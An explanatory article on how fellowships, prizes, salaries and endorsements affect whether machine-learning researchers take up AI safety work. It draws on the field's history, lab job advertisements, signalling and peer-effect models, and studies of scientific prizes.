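# Making AI safety research prestigious to mainstream machine-learning talent: fellowships, awards, rankings and their effects

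## What does it mean to make AI safety research prestigious?

AI safety research aims to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence systems. Since the late 2010s, funders, non-profit organisations and AI companies have tried to raise its standing in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which systems learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. They have paid for PhD fellowships, run selective short research programmes, offered prizes and gathered endorsements from famous scientists. Their guess is that strong students and researchers will choose safety more often if it earns them prestige, meaning esteem among the people whose opinions affect their careers.

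### What the words cover

The broad definition of safety research appears almost everywhere. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds it in an early technical agenda, the US AI Safety Institute's statement of purpose and the Wikipedia entry. This definition covers a lot of work. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) lists four kinds: making systems withstand unusual or hostile conditions, detecting hazards, steering systems towards what people intend (alignment), and reducing dangers from the setting where people use them.

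Many people who say "AI safety" mean something narrower: work to prevent advanced AI from causing human extinction or permanently escaping human control. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about that risk. The distinction between the broad and narrow senses matters for prestige because a computer scientist can respect work on robustness and still find talk of extinction absurd. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls in *Diary of a Doomer* (2026) that safety first entered the mainstream in a "sanitized" form that left out extinction.

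Capabilities work is research and engineering meant mainly to make AI systems more able. One project often improves both capabilities and safety. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) uses the term "capabilities externalities" for the gains in general ability that come from safety work. It gives truthfulness as an example, since a method that makes a model more truthful may well make it more useful in general. The paper recommends that researchers report both effects and show that the balance moved towards safety. Instead, research tends to be labelled according to who produced it. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes "safety by association", in which a paper counts as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher released it.

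The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours points out in *AI safety technical research* that academics also do plenty of relevant work without calling it safety, such as research on how models reach their outputs or on inputs that fool them. Any count of people who "went into safety" therefore depends partly on who uses the word.

Mainstream machine learning, finally, means the researchers, departments, conferences and companies whose judgements decide reputation in machine learning at large.

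### Who confers reputation

Anonymous paper reviewers are the first of several gatekeepers in a machine-learning career. 80,000 Hours estimates that to enter one of the top 20 PhD programmes, an applicant probably needs something like a first-author paper at a workshop (a smaller meeting attached to a conference) and a third-author paper at a major conference such as NeurIPS or ICML. An undergraduate whose best work is on a web forum can't count it towards these credentials, because it hasn't been through this review.

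A student's adviser also has a large say in what the student works on, and later writes the reference letters. Krueger describes a period around the arrival of large language models when students wanted to work on alignment and their professors told them it was a waste of time. He had that conversation half a dozen times at every AI conference he attended.

Peers judge faster than either. Adam Gleave, founder of the safety non-profit FAR.AI, says in Celia Ford's Transformer essay *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that people have usually seen the big conference papers on Twitter before the conference starts. Peers also decide what a student can say out loud. The first part of *Diary of a Doomer* tells how Krueger joined Montreal in 2013, when it was one of the best places in the world for deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks). When he told labmates over drinks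 that superhuman AI would "eat the earth", they looked at him as if he were crazy. Later one of his supervisors, Yoshua Bengio, played down such worries on Radio Canada and posted the broadcast to the group's mailing list. Krueger objected, and a thread of 66 replies followed, 21 of them his and 11 Bengio's. Bengio has since changed his mind and now campaigns on these risks.

Krueger dissented openly and still became a professor. But the people put off by the mockery left no accounts of their own, so we can't learn from his recollections how many there were.

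The last group is companies and hiring committees, and companies have come to rely a little less on academic credentials. According to 80,000 Hours, Google DeepMind's safety team has said it would probably interview an engineer who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic said much the same of anyone who could fix a very serious bug in a major software library within a few weeks. A person can pass either test without a famous adviser, but both tests are for engineers. The vast majority of research leads, who choose the projects, hold a PhD, so students who want to lead research still have reason to impress reviewers and advisers.

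### Why safety research grew up outside

Safety research in the narrower sense began far from these gatekeepers. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005 in Oxford's philosophy faculty. Ford's essay describes what grew from them as a "parallel universe" where young researchers train, find money and publish among themselves. Her main explanation is that peer review takes months, and people who expect human-level AI within a few years do not want to wait.

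Luke Muehlhauser, soon to be the Singularity Institute's director, wrote in *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals* (2011) that the institute had no publications in established peer-reviewed journals, unlike almost every other research institute of its age. Language models were not yet advancing rapidly, so their pace does not explain the lack of journal papers. The institute's staff worked faster by skipping hundreds of papers that Muehlhauser called mostly useless and by not writing in the expected style, but academics never saw the work. He argued that journal papers would make the institute's views look "less cult-like".

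That April he made the opposing case in *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* (2011). He argued that web articles had drawn more attention than journal articles, that journal publication took time and money and was harder for novel work, and that it was easier to influence academics who had already overcome these obstacles. So the separation, and the debate over whether it was worthwhile, began well before the pace of frontier AI could explain either, though that pace later gave people another reason to stay outside.

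Ford writes that the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016, which matches the funder's grant page. Her claim that established academics, including Russell, brought alignment to mainstream machine-learning researchers is too strong. Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, did speak out from 2013. But according to the second part of *Diary of a Doomer*, deep-learning researchers dismissed him as a representative of "good old fashioned AI", so his prestige did not carry over to the most successful part of the field.

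Ford also reports three reasons that safety researchers outside academia tend to give for not publishing in the usual venues. Her source is Krueger's *Publish or perish* (2023), which he calls a "stylized recounting" of a few conversations. He also aimed it at only one of three safety communities, the one around the online forums, and not at academics or company researchers. (Krueger is a source for both corrections and one of Ford's interviewees, so a good deal of this history rests on one man's memory.)

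Meanwhile, AI safety researchers outside the mainstream kept building their own venues. The entry *AI Alignment Forum* on the Effective Altruism Forum dates a first specialist site to about 2015 and its successor, the Alignment Forum, to October 2018. The founders said at the launch that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal instead. The forum began with 50 to 100 members, and nearly three years later it had several hundred contributors and about two thousand posts, according to its *Welcome & FAQ!*.

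Most of the money came from donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good. The best known, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI since January 2024, Ford reports. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

Researchers gained speed, a free choice of topic, and money that government agencies were slow to offer. They gave up outside scrutiny and what Ford calls academia's "inherited legitimacy". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, told Ford that academics felt the kind of suspicion people have of someone recruiting for a religion.

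In an exchange beneath *Publish or perish*, one respondent said that direct contact and informal writing had put his ideas before far more neuroscientists than journal papers would have done. Another replied that the first was unusually proactive and had a PhD, and that early-career people without a "legible record" struggle to be taken seriously. The second respondent seems right. Leaving the mainstream's reputation system is harder for a student without a credential than for someone who already has one, and students are the people safety programmes most want to recruit.

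### The case for seeking prestige

Proponents have argued for prestige since at least 2011, but they want different things from it. Muehlhauser wanted critics and collaborators, and thought able academics would not spend an afternoon on ideas that had never passed journal review. Open Philanthropy hoped its $5,555,550 grant to Russell's centre would help establish safety as a field and make it easier for researchers to learn about it and work on it (*UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI*, 2016). *The role of academia in AI Safety* argues for "a respected academic field" because academia is how the world tells knowledge from quackery.

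Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, who are setting up a peer-reviewed journal, write in *An Alignment Journal* that they want participation to be "status-accruing" for authors, editors and reviewers. They have in mind theoretical work that deserves stricter assessment than a blog post gets but is unlikely to be accepted at a machine-learning conference, where a better benchmark score improves a paper's chances.

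Other proponents focus on people who already build AI. *Reshaping the AI Industry* suggests that if arguments don't persuade these people, better careers and more interesting research might, and that safety researchers could help by choosing problems that suit current tastes.

The boldest version is a proposal on a forum for effective altruists to recruit capabilities researchers through one-to-one conversations and to keep the safety community "enthusiastic, social, and prestigious" with fellowships, retreats and eminent guests. Its reasoning is that AI companies have so much money that trying to outbid them for talent will eventually stop working. Fossil-fuel companies also pay well, but a job at one brings little esteem. If safety work could gain a similar advantage in esteem over capabilities work, it might attract people it cannot afford to outbid for. The argument depends on whether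 low esteem has left fossil-fuel companies short of good engineers, and the proposal offers no evidence that it has.

A critic replied that more than 10,000 people attended NeurIPS in 2019, that including engineers brings the number of people in the field into the hundreds of thousands, and that most of them like their work, pay and status. The critic also argued that safety had too few mentors to absorb many converts and that efforts to make it prestigious to mainstream talent were already under way. A supporter answered that fewer than a thousand people really advance general capabilities, which would make the group small enough to court individually.

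That answer does not address another of the critic's points. If each doubling of effort in a field produces about the same amount of progress, the progress one extra person adds is inversely proportional to the field's size. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 people work on safety and 30,000 on capabilities. Someone who moves from capabilities to safety then adds a hundred times as much to safety, proportionally, as they take away from capabilities. On this assumption, recruiting a capabilities researcher is valuable for their skill and hardly at all for the loss to capabilities, so recruiting an equally able physicist would be nearly as valuable.

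### Three aims

Field-building is deliberate work to enlarge or strengthen a research field by recruiting, training, funding and connecting people. Its advocates often conflate three aims, each of which needs different evidence.

One aim is to recruit people who would not otherwise have entered the field. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* gives an example. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now work in safety full time. 80,000 Hours says that if the courses made each of those people around 10% more likely to join, BlueDot deserves credit for nearly 100 careers. The arithmetic is correct, since about 909 of 1,000 entrants would have joined anyway and 91 are extra, but the estimate depends entirely on the 10% figure, which is an assumption.

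The 909 were already on their way to useful work, but the courses may still have served the second aim by getting them there sooner. If they saved each person six months, that makes about 450 person-years, compared with 910 from the 91 extra recruits if each stays for a decade. Speeding people up can therefore be worth a good deal, but it is poor evidence that a programme changed anyone's mind, and a list of alumni with safety jobs is not enough to distinguish the two effects.

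Field-builders' third aim is to get people who will never work on safety to treat it as a normal subject. These people referee safety papers, supervise students who work on safety and sit on hiring committees. The aim can be met without recruiting anybody. By 2016 the agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and a first workshop at a top conference had given the subject some legitimacy, and Krueger noticed the change in conversation. When strangers at conferences asked what he worked on, he would say he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone. They would say this was cool and go back to describing their own work on computer vision.

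Safety research can also gain acceptance without much help from field-builders. Krueger attributes the later surge of interest to the practical usefulness of alignment methods for large language models, rather than to curiosity or fear of extinction. Safety papers at NeurIPS are therefore evidence of acceptance, but weak evidence that a fellowship or prize caused it, and weaker evidence that anyone changed career.

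### A prestigious programme or a prestigious field

MATS is a large mentored research programme in AI safety that has run since the winter of 2021–22. Ford reports that its applications rose roughly twentyfold in three years and that admission is now nearly as competitive as Harvard's. This means a place at MATS is hard to get, but it doesn't prove that safety research has become prestigious. An employer can value the place only because its holder beat many other applicants, while thinking little of safety as a subject. The holder can then use the credential to get a job in capabilities work.

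The outputs are just as ambiguous. In a reply to Ford on Transformer, one reader says that most MATS participants publish at a main conference. If so, they leave with a credential that mainstream machine-learning researchers already respect, whatever those researchers think of the topic.

The programme's prestige and the field's would have different effects. Employers outside safety will favour alumni of a prestigious programme even for work unrelated to safety. If the field itself is prestigious, an ordinary adviser in an ordinary department will agree to let a student without a fellowship write her thesis on alignment.

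## How does a field's standing affect career choices?

A PhD student choosing between a thesis on alignment and one on making models more capable will think about salary, interest and what other people will think of the choice. Economists and sociologists of science describe four ways a field's standing can affect this choice. Researchers may accept lower pay for work that earns esteem. Employers may take an award or a fellowship as a sign of ability. Early recognition may attract more recognition. And people may join a field because able people they know have already joined it. Most of the evidence comes from studies of biologists and other scientists, so applying it to machine learning takes some guesswork.

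### Esteem as part of pay

Workers sometimes accept a lower wage for a job that has some other attraction, and economists call the difference a compensating differential. Scientists may accept lower pay in return for recognition. The sociologist Robert Merton described how scientists publish a discovery quickly and give up ownership of it in exchange for credit for being first. That credit brings reputation, posts at prestigious institutions and money for further research. These rewards motivate only people who want them, and economists call that preference a "taste for science".

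*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 1999) estimated how much salary scientists give up to be allowed to publish. Between June 1998 and June 1999, Scott Stern, an economist at MIT, surveyed biologists who were looking for permanent research jobs, most of them postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a PhD). He kept the 66 who had at least two research offers, 166 offers in all, with salaries averaging a little over $60,000. He compared offers made to the same person in one job search because the best researchers tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, which would distort a comparison between people. Offers that allowed publishing paid about a quarter less than offers to the same person that did not, although the two kinds paid about the same across the whole sample.

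The estimated pay discount for jobs that allow publishing is fragile. Only 123 offers had usable salary data, and more than nine in ten offers allowed publishing, so the comparison depends on roughly a dozen that did not. When Stern excluded university jobs, the discount shrank and was only marginally significant. But his other measures point the same way. Among non-academic employers, those with the strongest incentives to publish paid about 20% less than those with the weakest. He also asked people to rank their offers, and only 16 of 53 ranked their best-paid offer first for freedom to choose projects. His analysis of the rankings controlled for how good each offer was for the person's career, which makes it less likely that people accepted lower pay just to earn more later.

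Stern's result makes it plausible that people will give up pay for esteem, but it doesn't measure how much they would give up to work on a more admired topic. The biologists he studied were choosing whether to take part in open science, not between an admired topic and a ridiculed one. University researchers can publish capabilities work as freely as safety work, so their choice between those fields isn't a choice about openness.

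People also differ in how much they value peer recognition. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) reports a survey of more than 400 science and engineering PhD students about how much they wanted independence, publications, peer recognition and basic research. Students who preferred a job in industry valued these less and cared more about salary and access to resources. If machine-learning students are similar, making safety research more prestigious in academia would mostly attract those who already lean towards universities, and would do less to attract those who want high pay and a lot of computing power. However, the survey recorded preferences at one time, and students may adjust what they say they value to fit the career they already expect.

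### How large is the pay gap?

How much a field's standing affects career choices depends on which two jobs a person is comparing. The leading AI companies advertise almost the same salaries for safety and capabilities work.

OpenAI has advertised some safety posts at the same pay as posts outside safety. In August 2026, it offered $295,000 to $445,000 plus equity (shares in the company) for a safety post, *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*. The range was the same for *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* in June and for a capabilities post in May that covered reasoning and reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results. A higher range, $380,000 to $500,000, applied to both *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* and a research post outside safety.

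Anthropic's American salaries look similar for model-building and safety jobs. In January 2026 it offered $340,000 to $425,000 for a *Research Engineer, Pre-training*, who works on the main stage of building a language model, and in March it offered $350,000 to $500,000 for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. By May the range for a *Research Engineer, Pretraining* had widened to $350,000–$850,000, the same as for a *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, who studies how models work inside. The type of job can matter more than the field, since the maximum for a *Research Engineer, Interpretability* was only $560,000 in April.

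London is an exception. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)* offered £250,000 to £435,000, while its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) offered £250,000 to £270,000. The top of the pretraining range is 61% higher. Some of that difference may be because the pretraining job requires five days a week in the office and work on evenings and weekends when a new model launches.

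Base salary is also only part of the pay. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough annual figures of $1 million for a typical researcher at a leading company, more than $30 million for the stars and $50,000 for a postdoc. If the $1 million figure is about right, equity and bonuses make up half or more of what many of these company researchers earn. The advertisements do not list the amount of equity for each post, so equal salary ranges are good but incomplete evidence of equal pay.

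The academic gap is far larger. A postdoc on $50,000 earns 83% less than the lowest salary in OpenAI's advertisements, before any equity. A discount of a quarter, as in Stern's study, would cover $74,000 of the $245,000 gap, or about 30%. Postdocs in capabilities research face the same gap, so it keeps people out of universities in general, and making safety more prestigious wouldn't remove it. Independent non-profits have no shares to offer, so even one that matched a company's base salaries would leave its staff well short of the company's total pay.

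The highest salaries may also pull people towards capabilities work. Epoch AI attributes these salaries to the "superstar effect", in which slightly more ability brings much higher pay. Suppose a company can run only ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher learns something from two of them, and a star learns something from three. Hiring more very good researchers does not help, because they learn from the same two experiments, and the star's extra contribution goes into a product with about a billion users. Epoch AI's examples are people hired to build more capable models. If a student believed that capabilities work gave them a 1% chance of a job paying $30 million a year, that chance would be worth $300,000 a year in expected pay, about as much as a starting salary. It is unclear how many students think this way.

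So a modest gain in esteem could decide a choice between two teams at one company, but would seldom decide one between a company and a university.

### Credentials as signals of ability

Prestige can also raise a person's later pay. The economist Michael Spence showed in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how a credential can do this even if it teaches its holder nothing.

In Michael Spence's example, an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able worker is worth 1, but the employer can't tell them apart. Both can study for a qualification. Reaching level y takes effort equivalent to y in pay for the less able worker, and half that for the able worker. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone who reaches a required level and 1 to everybody else. If the required level is above 1, the less able worker doesn't study, because the effort would outweigh the extra pay of 1. If it is below 2, the able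 worker still gains by studying. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers correctly, and the employers' belief that qualified people are better turns out to be true.

A credential signals ability because able people can get it more easily. A competitive fellowship does this whether or not its fellows learn much, and it helps most when an employer has little other evidence, as with an undergraduate who has published no papers.

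Expanding a fellowship programme can weaken the signal it sends to employers. Suppose, as in Spence's model, that an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and any other worker is worth 1. An employer who knows that four-fifths of a programme's fellows are able will value each fellow at 1.8. If the programme doubles its intake and only two-fifths of the extra fellows are able, that value falls to 1.6 for every fellow. A programme that tries to recruit as many people as possible may therefore lose some of the prestige that attracted them.

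Employers differ in which signals they want. OpenAI favours people with at least two years in AI safety for its risk-mitigation post. For its agent-safety post, it wants strong research or engineering ability but doesn't require earlier safety work, so a safety fellowship would help an applicant mainly as proof of technical skill. Anthropic doesn't require formal education credentials of its alignment candidates, but it lists a master's degree or PhD among the qualifications for its pre-training post.

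A student's choice of topic can also signal ability. If hiring committees believe that able students avoid safety, they will count a safety thesis against its author. Able students then have a reason to avoid the topic, so the committees keep seeing few strong safety theses, and the belief can persist even if it began as a mistake. A few visibly excellent students could weaken it by writing safety theses anyway, but they would hurt their own job prospects, and later students would get most of the benefit.

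### How recognition accumulates

In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), Merton argued that well-known scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. He named the effect after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. Much of his evidence came from Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who said they got too much of the credit for papers written with junior colleagues.

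For a young researcher, the process might begin with a fellowship that brings a better-known mentor. The mentor's name gets the researcher's first paper more readers. The next committee sees both the fellowship and the attention, and makes another award. This can quickly separate two equally able students. Suppose that each year a student with no award has a 20% chance of getting one, and a student who already has an award has a 40% chance. If only one of them wins in the first year, that student can expect two more awards over the next five years, while the other can expect about 1.3.

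Winners do better than losers under both signalling and the Matthew effect. Signalling reveals ability that winners already had, whereas the Matthew effect gives them an advantage over people who were equally able. Telling the two apart requires comparing winners and losers who were about equally good at the time, as Thijs Bol and colleagues did with Dutch grant applicants close to the funding line.

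The Matthew effect gives established researchers a reason to stay in their field. Someone with ten years of recognition in computer vision loses some of that advantage by moving to a field where few people know their work. A new student has no such recognition to lose and may find it easier to get noticed in a small field with few rivals. That early recognition will help later only if committees outside the field respect it.

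### Joining because able peers join

A student may prefer safety research and still not enter the field because everyone they admire works on something else. Peers provide conversation, co-authors and, later, job offers. If many students feel this way, each is waiting for the others to enter first.

A small model shows what can follow. It is an illustration, and its numbers do not describe any real group. Each student's interest in safety has a value m, and these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of peers who choose safety is x, and their company is worth s·x to each student, where s measures how much peers matter. The career gap g is what a student gives up in pay and prospects by choosing safety. The student chooses safety if

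m + s·x ≥ g.

The share of students who meet this condition is 1 − g + s·x, if that value is between 0 and 1. The group is in equilibrium when this share equals x.

If g = 0.9 and s = 0.5, 10% of students would choose safety without peer influence. With peer influence, the share is x = 0.1 + 0.5x, so x = 0.2. If an award or a famous supporter then raises the value that everyone puts on safety by 0.05, the effect is like a $5,000 raise, assuming one unit is worth $100,000 a year. This directly persuades another 5% of students, who persuade a further 2.5%, then 1.25%, and so on, until x reaches 0.3. The total rise is 10 percentage points, twice the direct effect. If the added value disappears, x gradually returns to 0.2, so a funder has to keep paying to maintain the result.

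Peers matter much more in a second case, with g = 1.2 and s = 1.5. The gap is now larger than anyone's interest, so nobody will choose safety first. The equation x = 1.5x − 0.2 gives x = 0.4, a tipping point where the group stays only if it starts exactly there. If 35% of students choose safety, only 32.5% will want to in the next round, then under 29%, and eventually none. If 45% choose it, 47.5% will want to next, then 51%, and eventually all of them.

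Here, the same lift of 0.05 moves the tipping point from 0.4 to 0.3. If nobody is in safety yet, the lift has no effect, because even the most interested student faces a gap of 1.15. If 35% are already there, the share rises to 37.5% and then to just over 41%. That is above the original tipping point, so the share will keep growing even if the funder withdraws the lift. Under these conditions, a short push could change a field permanently, but it would be wasted if it came too early.

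The model leaves out the supply of jobs and mentors, which would stop real growth long before everyone had joined. It also assumes that people are always more willing to join when others do. Some people choose safety because it is neglected, and they have less reason to join as others do. For a group of such people, s would be negative. With s = −0.5 and g = 0.9, the lift of 0.05 would raise the share only from 6.7% to 10%, two-thirds of the direct effect, because each person who joined would make others less likely to join.

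To learn which case holds, a researcher would have to measure how much the share of students choosing safety rises when the share of their peers who choose it rises by one percentage point. If the increase is less than one point, the group settles at a single share and prestige has a limited multiplier. If it is more than one point over some range, a tipping point is possible. The increase depends on s and on how many students are close to changing their minds, so measuring the average level of interest is not enough. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why with an imaginary crowd of 100 people. One person will riot alone, another will join if one person is rioting, another if two are, and so on up to 99, so everybody ends up rioting. If the person who needed one companion needs two instead, the riot stops at one person, though the average number of companions needed has hardly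 changed.

Counting friends who make the same choice can overstate peer influence, because students in one laboratory may all turn to safety after trying the same new model or hearing the same lecture. Researchers could survey students about hypothetical jobs that differ in salary, topic and number of strong colleagues, and estimate how much pay they would give up for a preferred topic or more strong colleagues. They could then use Stern's method to check the answers against the real choices of people who hold both safety and capabilities offers. They could also compare similar departments where an able student happened to choose safety in one but not in the other. Without such studies of machine-learning students, any claim that safety is near a tipping point is a guess.

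### How a movement gains standing

In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, the sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005) ask what brings people together in organised efforts to advance ideas that conflict with a field's norms. They argue that such efforts are political because they would change who gets positions, attention and money.

The theory has four propositions. A movement is more likely to appear when high-status people are unhappy with the main direction of their field. It is more likely to succeed if it has resources such as jobs, funding and prestige, and places where members can spend time with potential recruits. Its success also depends on presenting its ideas in a way that fits the concerns people in the field already have.

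AI safety researchers noticed this theory early. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Muehlhauser (2014), who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, interviewed Frickel, one of the theory's creators. Frickel said scientists are largely mistaken to believe that the best new ideas drive science. He argued that ideas succeed when their supporters build networks and alliances, so a good idea is necessary but not enough.

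The history of AI safety fits some of this. The version that entered the mainstream first was "sanitized" to leave out extinction, an example of fitting ideas to existing concerns. Deep-learning researchers dismissed Stuart Russell despite his fame, which suggests that status counts mainly among people who recognise it, and makes Yoshua Bengio's later support more valuable. The history fits the proposition about high-status complaints less well, because the movement was active for more than a decade before senior machine-learning researchers took it up. That doesn't refute a claim about what is "more likely", but it shows how hard the claim is to test.

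Frickel described the theory as still under development and said that case studies, the usual method, reveal little about general patterns. He wanted studies that compare movements across disciplines, countries and decades. Funders can therefore use the theory to identify factors that plausibly help a movement succeed, but not to estimate what another famous supporter or summer programme would achieve.

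The proposition about meeting places does add to the peer model. Students respond more to the people around them than to a worldwide average. If 2% of all machine-learning students work on safety, a building with 30 safety fellows still gives each of them a peer group almost entirely in safety. Such a group can stay above a tipping point even when the field as a whole is far below it. The effect may not last once the fellows return to departments where the share is 2% again.

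### The cost of changing topic

Everything so far concerns people who are still choosing a field, and moving researchers who have already chosen seems to be expensive. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) describes a study of targeted grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. For each grant competition, the NIH set aside about $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children.

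Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, first asked whether winning such a grant changed what scientists did. He compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years.

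He then estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to apply for grants on topics further from their earlier work. His data covered the money available in each competition, how close its topic was to each scientist's past research, and whether the scientist entered. A scientist would expect roughly $4 million for changing their research by 30%, which is more than any common NIH grant provides. According to the abstract of an earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a change of one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", needs four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

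A grant topic's similarity to scientists' earlier work affected whether they applied much more than money did. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times as large an effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile. The published paper, Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), also found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

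These sums are grants, which pay for staff, equipment and materials, so $4 million for a biomedical laboratory can't be compared with a machine-learning researcher's pay. Winning an NIH grant brings recognition too, and Myers's figures do not separate the recognition from the money. Moving from capabilities to safety may also be easier, because much of the code and many of the methods are the same. OpenAI's agent-safety job is open to people who only recently came to see safety as important, which suggests that the company expects their skills to carry over.

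Even so, the importance of earlier work is a good reason to approach people early. A first-year PhD student has no laboratory to refit and little published work to leave behind. The effects Myers found faded over four or five years, which is most of a PhD. By the end of the PhD, the student's skills, co-authors and references would all come from the new topic.

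## Do prizes draw researchers into a field?

Prizes cost little compared with the grants needed to make scientists change topic. The 99 most prestigious international science prizes together pay out about $64 million a year, according to *The missing Nobels* (Agarwal, Angeli and Gaule, 2026). Myers estimates that it takes roughly $4 million to shift one biomedical scientist's research by 30%, so the same money spent on grants would shift the research of about 16 scientists by that much. If prizes attract even a few hundred researchers to neglected subjects, they cost far less per researcher than grants do.

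Recognition prizes, such as the Nobels, reward past achievements that nobody specified in advance. Inducement prizes promise a reward for solving a stated problem, as Britain's eighteenth-century Longitude Prize did for finding a ship's position at sea. People who enter a field for an inducement prize have a reason to leave once somebody has won it. A recognition prize sets no problem, so it can attract people only by changing what they think of a topic or of their own prospects in it. The best evidence on whether prizes enlarge a field concerns recognition prizes.

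### How prizewinning topics grew

*Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) covers 405 prizes, including the Turing Award in computing, awarded about 2,900 times in total between 1970 and 2007. It links these prizes to 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines and follows each topic from ten years before its first prize to ten years after.

Jin and colleagues compared each prizewinning topic with five topics from the same discipline that had won no prize. As a group, the comparison topics had grown at the same rate as the winners in each of the ten years before the prize on six measures: papers, citations, the citations of a topic's leading scientists, the number of scientists who kept working on it, new entrants, and "stars" (scientists among the 5% most cited in the discipline).

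They measured the gap in each year as

Δ = log(Y) − log(matched Y),

where Y is the prizewinning topic's figure and matched Y is the average for its five partners. Subtracting one logarithm from another gives the logarithm of the ratio, so raising e to the power Δ recovers the ratio itself. Ten years after the prize, the average Δ for new entrants was 0.3129. Since e^0.3129 is about 1.367, prizewinning topics were gaining 36.7% more new entrants than their partners, or about 137 for every 100.

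Of the 137 entrants, about 63 (46%) were publishing their first paper and about 74 had already published on something else. Prizewinning topics also had 47% more stars than their partners, kept 55% more of their existing scientists and produced 40% more papers. The gap opened in the year after the prize and reached 17–30% after five years, depending on the measure, and 25–55% after ten.

The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman argued that a prize could work either way, by advertising a topic's prospects or by suggesting that its best work was already done. On average, the growth of prizewinning topics fits the first possibility better. But only 60% of them outgrew the five topics they were matched with, so a funder who pays for one prize has only slightly better than even odds of seeing that result.

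More research money doesn't seem to explain the growth, at least in biomedicine. Jin and colleagues separately analyzed 2,853 prizewinning topics with NIH grants. Before the prize, these topics had no more NIH money than the topics they were matched with, and their funding stayed level afterwards, yet they still grew more. The analysis leaves out money from other funders, such as private foundations, which pay for much of AI safety research.

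The study's topics are also much narrower than AI safety. Each discipline has about 600 of them, so a typical topic is closer in size to interpretability. If an interpretability prize attracted people already working on other safety problems, they would count as new entrants to interpretability, but the safety field would be no larger.

### Did the prizes cause the growth?

Jin and colleagues call the relationship non-causal because committees do not choose winners at random. The specialists on them know things that publication counts don't capture, such as an unpublished result or a new instrument that laboratories want, so they may pick topics that are about to grow anyway.

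The hidden advantage would not have to be large. A topic that grows 3.2% a year faster than the topics it is matched with will be 36.7% ahead after ten years. Matching on past growth can't rule out such an advantage if committees can predict a topic's future slightly better than its publication record alone would allow, which is plausible because much of a specialist's work is judging what is promising.

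The timing is some evidence that prizes draw researchers in, since growth that would have happened anyway need not begin in the year after an award. However, the same breakthrough can persuade both a committee to give a prize and other scientists to enter the topic, in which case the prize and the growth would coincide even if the prize had no effect.

How Jin and colleagues assigned topics to winners makes the result harder to interpret. They linked each prize to every topic on which the winner had published at least ten papers, whether or not the committee had honoured that work. They chose this threshold because it fits the topics Wikipedia lists winners as "known for". If a prize attracts researchers by praising one idea, including the winner's other topics should dilute the measured effect, and the effect on the honoured topic would be larger than 36.7%. But the growth may come from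 the winners themselves, who are often famous, run large laboratories and have former students across the discipline. If so, a prize for a little-known researcher might produce much less growth.

Brian Uzzi makes a stronger claim in Physics World's *Scientific fields that are awarded prizes see subsequent research boon, finds study*. He says that he and his colleagues found no evidence that money drives science, and adds, "Rather, it is a prize that has that effect." The published analysis doesn't support that sentence. He also suggests that scientists look for areas with the best returns and take a prize for recent work as a sign of a coming boom. That explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't ask scientists why they had moved.

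Jin and colleagues found that a topic's growth after a prize was most strongly related to how soon the prize followed the winner's first work on the topic. When this gap was one standard deviation shorter, Δ for new entrants was 13.8% higher, which would raise the average advantage from about 37% to 43%. Δ for citations was also 5.3% higher for prizes confined to one discipline and 1.9% higher for prizes that came with money. These comparisons have the same weakness as the main result, since a committee that honours recent work may be choosing topics with more growth left in them.

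### What happens to winners and their rivals

A prize may not keep the winner in the field. George Borjas and Kirk Doran compared winners of the Fields Medal, which goes to mathematicians under 40, with contenders whose early work was about as good. According to a summary by Agarwal and colleagues, medallists later published less than other leading mathematicians and explored more new topics. A medal gives its holder the standing to try something unfamiliar, and a prominent safety researcher could use that freedom to leave safety. Winners of the John Bates Clark Medal in economics, however, published more after the award than a comparison group did, so lower output after a prize isn't a general rule.

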